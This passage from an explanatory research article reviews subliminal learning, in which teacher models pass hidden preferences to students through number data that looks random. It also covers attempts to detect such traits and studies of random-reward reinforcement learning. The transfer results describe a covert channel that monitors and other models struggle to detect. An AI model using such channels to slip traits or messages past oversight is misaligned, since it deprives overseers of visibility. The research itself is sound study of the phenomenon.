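They ran thousands of comparisons with different training settings. The table shows how often a student gave the animal's name a higher probability than every control student did, and the median gain in those cases.

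| Teacher and student | Runs above every control (percent) | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different text | 37 | 2.1 |
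| OLMo, different initial weights, same text | 48 | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37 | 2.5 |

The medians exclude unsuccessful runs, so average transfer across all runs was smaller. But successes were far too common to be luck. When the Pythia teacher and student differed in both initial weights and data order, 5,010 runs beat every control, whereas more than 586 would do so by chance only one time in 20. Preferences also transferred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. Transfer between language models therefore doesn't require shared initial weights, although it is much stronger when teacher and student are the same model.

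This is compatible with the one-step argument, which covers networks that share their weights and doesn't rule out transfer between networks that don't. But it conflicts with Li and colleagues' description of shared initialisation as a strict prerequisite. Even for digits, *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) found that compatible output layers matter and closely matched initial weights are unnecessary. *Subliminal Learning*, a summary of the published version of the original study, also mentions digit transfer between different initialisations.

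Compatible output layers could be enough. Suppose the teacher and student have identical, fixed output layers but different hidden layers. With enough extra outputs, the student can match the teacher's outputs only by producing the same hidden activations. The shared digit layer then turns those activations into the same answers, at least for the inputs used in training.

Language models get some of this compatibility without copying weights. The token for a number such as 7 stands for the same number in any two models that share a vocabulary, and pretraining on similar text also gives models similar associations. In OLMo, sharing the pretraining text was associated with slightly more transfer than sharing the initial weights. An extra output of the digit network, by contrast, has no meaning beyond its random weights, so nothing makes it correspond to the same output in an independently initialised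 network.

Transfer can be weak even when the teacher and student start from identical weights. Tang and colleagues gave preferences to teachers made from different pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-160M, then trained students from the same checkpoints on numbers the teachers generated. Transfer was weak at early checkpoints and rose sharply at later ones, even though the early teachers had acquired their preferences almost perfectly. The one-step argument applies to all these pairs, but it limits only the direction of the student's step, so the step can still be tiny. Some checkpoints also worked better as teachers than as students. Numbers from the teacher at 85,000 pretraining steps affected students from later checkpoints more than they affected a student from the same checkpoint.

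Transfer between different models was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs. But a teacher can raise the probability of "bear" even in text that never mentions animals, so the signal need not be hidden in unrelated tokens. When training used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost no transfer from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M remained once the researchers excluded animal names.

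### Which learners can use the signal

Anthropic reported that language models could not reliably detect the teachers' traits by classifying the data or by reading many examples of it. But with a copy of the original model's weights, Hadley and Gultepe calculated that model's gradients on numbers from steered teachers and found that the gradients were partly aligned with the teachers' steering vectors. The method worked better in Gemma than in Llama and failed for prompted teachers. It also needed the correct vectors for comparison, so it is far from a practical detector.

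A simplified example shows why it matters which model wrote the numbers. Suppose model A writes the number 7 in 12 percent of positions when it prefers cats and in 10 percent when it prefers dogs. For model B, the percentages are reversed. A list of 10,000 numbers contains 1,200 sevens. Someone who knows that model A wrote it can be almost certain that the model preferred cats, because a preference for dogs would give about 1,000 sevens, with a standard deviation of 30. Someone who thinks A and B equally likely, and has no other reason to expect either animal, learns nothing about the preference, because model A preferring cats and model B preferring dogs would explain the list equally well.

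The second person sees no pattern in the list that relates to the animal, much as someone without the seed sees no pattern in a pseudorandom string. A student that starts as a copy of model A already has the link between sevens and cats in its weights, so training on the list can make it more likely to name cats. A copy of model B might shift towards dogs instead. Whether data are random therefore depends partly on what the learner already shares with the source of the data. Two models with different initial weights but similar pretraining would share some of these links, which may be why transfer between them is usually weak but not absent.

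## Random rewards and random examples given to a trained language model

Some language models have become much better at mathematics after training that rewarded their answers at random. Random rewards can't carry a hidden signal about a teacher model's preferences, as numbers written by the teacher can. The models had already been trained on a huge amount of text, so it is unclear whether the random rewards taught them something or only brought out what they could already do. The same question arises when researchers put examples with random labels into a model's prompt.

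### Training on checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. A popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of G answers to one problem, drawing each token according to its own probabilities.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward r, normally 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
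3. The method subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, A.
4. Training makes the tokens of answers with positive advantages more likely, and those of answers with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose the first of four answers gets a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. If all four rewards are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

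### Why random rewards should cancel out

Now let a fair coin decide each reward. Write Sᵢ for the direction in which the weights would have to move to make answer i more likely. Before any clipping, the update is proportional to

g = (1/G) Σᵢ AᵢSᵢ.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove that its average is zero. The argument has three steps:

1. The model writes its answers before anyone tosses the coin, so the directions Sᵢ don't depend on the tosses.
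2. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 are as likely as 0, 1, 1, 1. The second set gives advantages of −1.73, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.58, exactly the opposite of the first.
3. Each advantage therefore averages zero, and so does g.

A biased coin gives the same result. Every answer has the same chance of being rewarded, so every answer has the same average advantage. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so that average is zero.

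*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a model is usually right, most of the answers penalised by random rewards will be correct, as will most of those rewarded. The model's accuracy is therefore not by itself a reason to expect random rewards to help it.

Even if the updates average zero, each one moves the weights, and over hundreds of updates the weights wander from their starting values. This can also change the model's average behaviour. If a weight starts at 0 and moves to 1 or −1 with equal probability, its average stays at 0, but the average of its square rises to 1. A model's accuracy also depends nonlinearly on its weights, so it could drift up or down, and the theory doesn't predict which.

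### How clipping can favour existing habits

GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and it uses clipping to keep the model from changing too much. For each token, let ρ be its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With the usual threshold of 0.2, training stops pushing a token's probability up once ρ exceeds 1.2, and stops pushing it down once ρ falls below 0.8.

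If a token starts with a probability of 0.9, clipping never blocks an upward push, because the upper limit is 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. If the probability falls below 0.72, however, clipping blocks further downward pushes but still allows upward ones. Random rewards push in both directions equally often, so blocking some of the downward pushes makes the token more likely on average. A token that starts at 0.1 can reach both of its limits, 0.12 and 0.08, so clipping can block pushes in either direction. Clipping can therefore strengthen whatever the model already does with confidence, whether or not it leads to correct answers.

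Clipping can only have an effect if the model's probabilities change between when it generates the answers and when it is updated. With a single update per batch, the probability ratio ρ is 1 for every token, so clipping does nothing.

### Gains from coin tosses

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with several kinds of reward. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where it had scored 49.4 percent before this training.

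| Reward | Which answers earn it | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those with the right final answer | 29.1 |
| Majority | Those that match the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that match a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of them, by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put something in an answer box | 13.8 |

Random rewards also worked when the probability of a reward was 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001. The model didn't change when the probability was zero, as expected.

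Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, gained little from random rewards or got worse. This matters because much of the research on such training relies on Qwen. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in reward programs, found that 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before the new training, the model did this in 65 percent of answers, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. It got 60.9 percent of those answers right, compared with 28.0 percent of the others. Training with random rewards gradually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 percent.

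The shift from words to code would have added about 10 points, roughly half the gain, if accuracy with code and accuracy without it had each stayed the same. This estimate is rough because the problems on which the model initially used code may have been easier. Averaged over the rewards, 58 percent of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from words to code.

The researchers also triggered the habit without any training by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 percent. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. A process that strengthens existing habits should therefore help one model and harm another, depending on their habits.

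Code use doesn't fully explain the gains. When Shao and colleagues rewarded incorrect answers only if they contained no Python, the model improved as much on MATH-500 as it had without that restriction, possibly because it also learned to repeat itself less.

The evidence that clipping strengthens these habits is mixed. In the main comparison, random rewards raised both the model's score and its use of code when clipping was on, but not within 650 steps when it was off. Other runs without clipping sometimes improved and sometimes got worse, apparently by chance.

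Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same main settings and got nearly the opposite result. Their runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping could decline. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence against the clipping explanation than this size comparison is. The larger part of the signal averages zero, and a small bias can add up over many steps, as it did in the students that Kitkana and Arora trained on static.

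Chen and colleagues also rule out a simple link between confidence and accuracy. Accuracy could rise both when training with clipping made the model's choices more predictable and when training without it made them less predictable.

### Test problems in the pretraining data

The model's training data may also have included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 percent of each problem and had them generate the rest. A model that completes a problem word for word was probably trained on it.

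| Test | Model | Problems completed exactly (percent) | Correct answers from the partial problem (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| MATH-500 | Llama3.1-8B | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | Llama3.1-8B | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The Qwen model could answer more than half of the MATH-500 problems without seeing the end of the question. It could not do this on LiveMathBench, whose problems appeared later. On this account, random rewards help the model retrieve answers it has already memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that middle layers retrieve these answers and later layers adapt to them. However, it treats problems as leaked if the model got them wrong before the training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion.

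Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic expressions, which it couldn't have seen. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. Results on AIME, a US mathematics contest, show a similar pattern. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems, but on the 2025 problems, which are newer than the models, the rewards that didn't use correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. AIME has 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

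Another weakness is the starting score from which gains are measured. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format, which wraps a question in extra markers, greatly lowered the base model's accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the model had without that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web page by Shao and colleagues, reports that a prompt unrelated to mathematics raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score 19.4 points above its score with the default prompt, nearly as much as training on random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples, since adding them requires no training. Tests of networks trained on noise images need an untrained baseline for the same reason.

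### Stronger models

Chen and colleagues think the model's strength matters more than contamination. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, although training without clipping later broke down. A smaller Qwen mathematics model, whose training data may well have included the test, did not improve in the same way. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on harder problems, its score fluctuated without improving much.

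To explain this, they compare random rewards with correct ones. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, the correct answers lose an average of

n(G − n)/G

of the centred reward that a reliable checker would have given them. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 if 8 answers are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. Strong models therefore suffer less damage, which fits the smoother training curves that Chen and colleagues observed.

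But the formula can't explain why accuracy rises. A reliable checker would have given the correct answers a total of exactly n(G − n)/G, so random rewards remove the whole signal on average, and strong models lose less only because they had less to gain from a reliable checker. The formula also gives the same loss for 2 correct answers as for 14. Chen and colleagues note that both the Llama base model and its teacher showed signs of having seen MATH-500, so the Llama result doesn't rule out contamination.

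### Identical answers and identical coin tosses

Mao and colleagues designed an experiment that could separate the effect of the learner from the effect of the answers it trains on. They used two copies of OLMo-2, a model whose developers have published versions from many points in its training. One copy came from the end of pretraining on 3.9 trillion tokens of mostly web text. The other had also gone through 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected data, including arithmetic word problems.

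Each copy wrote four answers to each of 500 generated word problems, and a coin toss determined the reward for each answer. Both copies then trained on both sets of answers without clipping. Within each comparison, they had the same rewards and the same starting adapter weights. The researchers repeated this 16 times and tested the trained copies on 200 other problems.

| Answers written by | Copy trained | Accuracy before (percent) | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy (percent) | Runs that gained over 10 points |
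|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 | 0 of 16 |
| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 | 3 of 16 |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 | 2 of 16 |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 | 6 of 16 |

The later copy reached 80 percent in one run after training on the earlier copy's poor answers. No run of the earlier copy finished above 14 percent, even when trained on the later copy's answers, although one reached 33 percent partway through.

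Most runs gained little, though, and only one of six tests planned in advance remained significant after correction for multiple testing. That test showed that the later copy's score changed more, in either direction, when both copies trained on the earlier copy's answers. The tests did not establish that the later copy improved more often.

The comparison also depends on the scoring, which partly measures whether a model stops after answering. The models sometimes answered a question and then invented another, and the scoring program might take its number from the invented one. When Mao and colleagues scored only the text before the next question, the earlier copy started at 41.5 percent and the later one at 14.5, the reverse of the original order. By this measure, random rewards made the earlier copy worse on average and raised the later copy to about 39 percent.

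### Random rewards throughout a model's development

In a larger experiment, Mao and colleagues trained 37 copies of OLMo-2 from different stages, with each copy now writing its own answers. These are the results for three of them:

| Copy | Accuracy before (percent) | Mean gain, correct rewards (points) | Mean gain, random rewards (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 34 billion tokens | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
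| End of pretraining | 2.5 | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Early in mid-training | 13.5 | 85.9 | 26.8 |

They call the model dormant early in pretraining, when it couldn't benefit even from correct rewards. By the end of pretraining they call it receptive, because correct rewards worked very well and random ones hardly at all. Random rewards sometimes produced large gains only in mid-training, the stage after pretraining, when they call the model autodidactic (self-taught).

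The name "autodidactic" overstates what happens in the last stage. Across the 12 copies from mid-training, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three of them. Of 96 runs, 15 finished at 50 percent or higher, but the models in those runs gave the right numbers without the answer line that the prompt had asked for. When the scoring required that line, none of the 15 reached 50 percent and 11 scored zero.

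### Prompts made of random tokens

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training problems with random tokens. They used a copy of the model from the end of mid-training, which scored 20.5 percent at the start. In one version, they replaced only the question and kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and the words marking the question and answer. In the other, they made the whole prompt random. Both versions used random rewards for training and real problems for testing.

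With the instruction in place, 4 of 32 runs gained more than 10 points, and the best finished at 68.5 percent. Eight runs fell to 5 percent or less, and the average dropped to 17.5 percent. With completely random prompts, every score recorded during training stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent.

The instruction clearly made training change scores more, for better or worse. Half of the runs with it changed by more than 10 points, and none of the runs without it did. The difference in large gains alone, 4 runs against 0, could be due to chance. The random tokens also differed somewhat, because the researchers removed digits and task-related words only from the second version, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

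With Qwen2.5-7B, 4 of the 8 runs that used the instruction gained more than 10 points, and one reached 91.5 percent. With entirely random prompts, scores stayed between 43 and 51 percent. The model didn't need real problems to improve, but something in the prompt had to get it to write mathematics. Otherwise, the random rewards made it more or less likely to write text that had little to do with solving problems.

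### What the experiments rule out

These results rule out each of the three explanations as a complete account:

- Clipping can't be necessary, because the experiment with shared answers didn't use it and still produced large gains.
- Stored answers to test problems can't explain gains on newly generated problems. They may still explain much of the gain on MATH-500, and OLMo-2 had seen many similar word problems.
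- The quality of the answers can't explain why the two copies responded differently, because they trained on the same correct and incorrect answers with the same rewards. Answer quality may still matter when a model trains on its own answers, which is the case that Chen and colleagues analysed.

Nobody has identified what made the later copy more responsive. The failure of random rewards on Wu and colleagues' arithmetic expressions also needs an explanation. Those expressions were longer and harder than the word problems. A small number of runs could also easily miss the effect, since most of Mao and colleagues' runs showed no large gain either.

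### Learned or brought out

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. Replacing the answer key with a false one would not change the training, because nothing in the training uses the key. Mao and colleagues prove this. Any information about correct answers must therefore come from the model's earlier training or from the prompts.

Reporting the best run uses the answer key. Choosing one run out of 32 conveys at most 5 bits, but that can be enough to distinguish a model that scores zero from one that scores 68.5 percent. Average scores better show what random rewards do, and for many of the OLMo copies these averages barely rose or fell.

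For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the evidence strongly suggests that training brought out an existing ability. A different prompt produced most of the same gain, and the model already used code in most of its answers. The February 2026 revision of the *Spurious Rewards* abstract acknowledges that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in capability. Training made the model more likely to use a method it already had.

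The case of OLMo-2 is less certain. A model could in principle get better at arithmetic without learning any facts about the world, as in self-play, but rewards assigned by coin toss don't favour correct steps over incorrect ones. A jump from 13.5 to 80 percent in 500 updates is easier to explain if the model could already do the arithmetic and the updates happened to make it do so more consistently. Mao and colleagues allow for this, saying that the model may only have found a better way of writing out its answers, but they don't claim that it already had the complete ability.

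### Random labels on examples in a prompt

A language model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The prompt might contain 16 film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, followed by a new review for the model to label. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the correct labels with random ones and tested 12 models, including GPT-3. Accuracy usually fell by no more than 5 percentage points.

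A learner whose only knowledge came from the random labels would be right half the time on a two-label task. The models did much better, so most of their ability to judge reviews must have come from pretraining. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly showed the models which labels to choose from, what kind of text to expect and how to format the answer. The instruction to solve a mathematics problem seems to have had a similar effect in the experiments with random tokens.

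Later work showed that correct labels often matter. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that their effect varies widely with the task, the model and the prompt, so a small average drop in accuracy can hide large drops in individual cases. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested labels that were consistently reversed. Small models mostly kept giving the answers they had learned in earlier training. Large models often followed the reversed labels, and their accuracy, measured against the correct labels, fell below chance. Large models could also learn to use labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar".

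Random labels can't show whether a model can learn a rule from its examples, because they contain no rule. A model that ignores the labels and a model that looks for a rule but finds none may both fall back on what they learned in pretraining. Reversed labels distinguish the two because they are consistently wrong, which gives the second model a rule to find.

More recent experiments remove familiar tasks altogether. Mao and colleagues describe 2025 work by Niu and others, who built prompts from random tokens arranged in new patterns. Models could continue these patterns, which they can't have memorised, but they did so less reliably with some tokens than with others. In Pythia models, the ability appeared earlier in pretraining for common tokens than for rare ones. The models picked up the patterns from the prompt, using an ability they had developed during pretraining.
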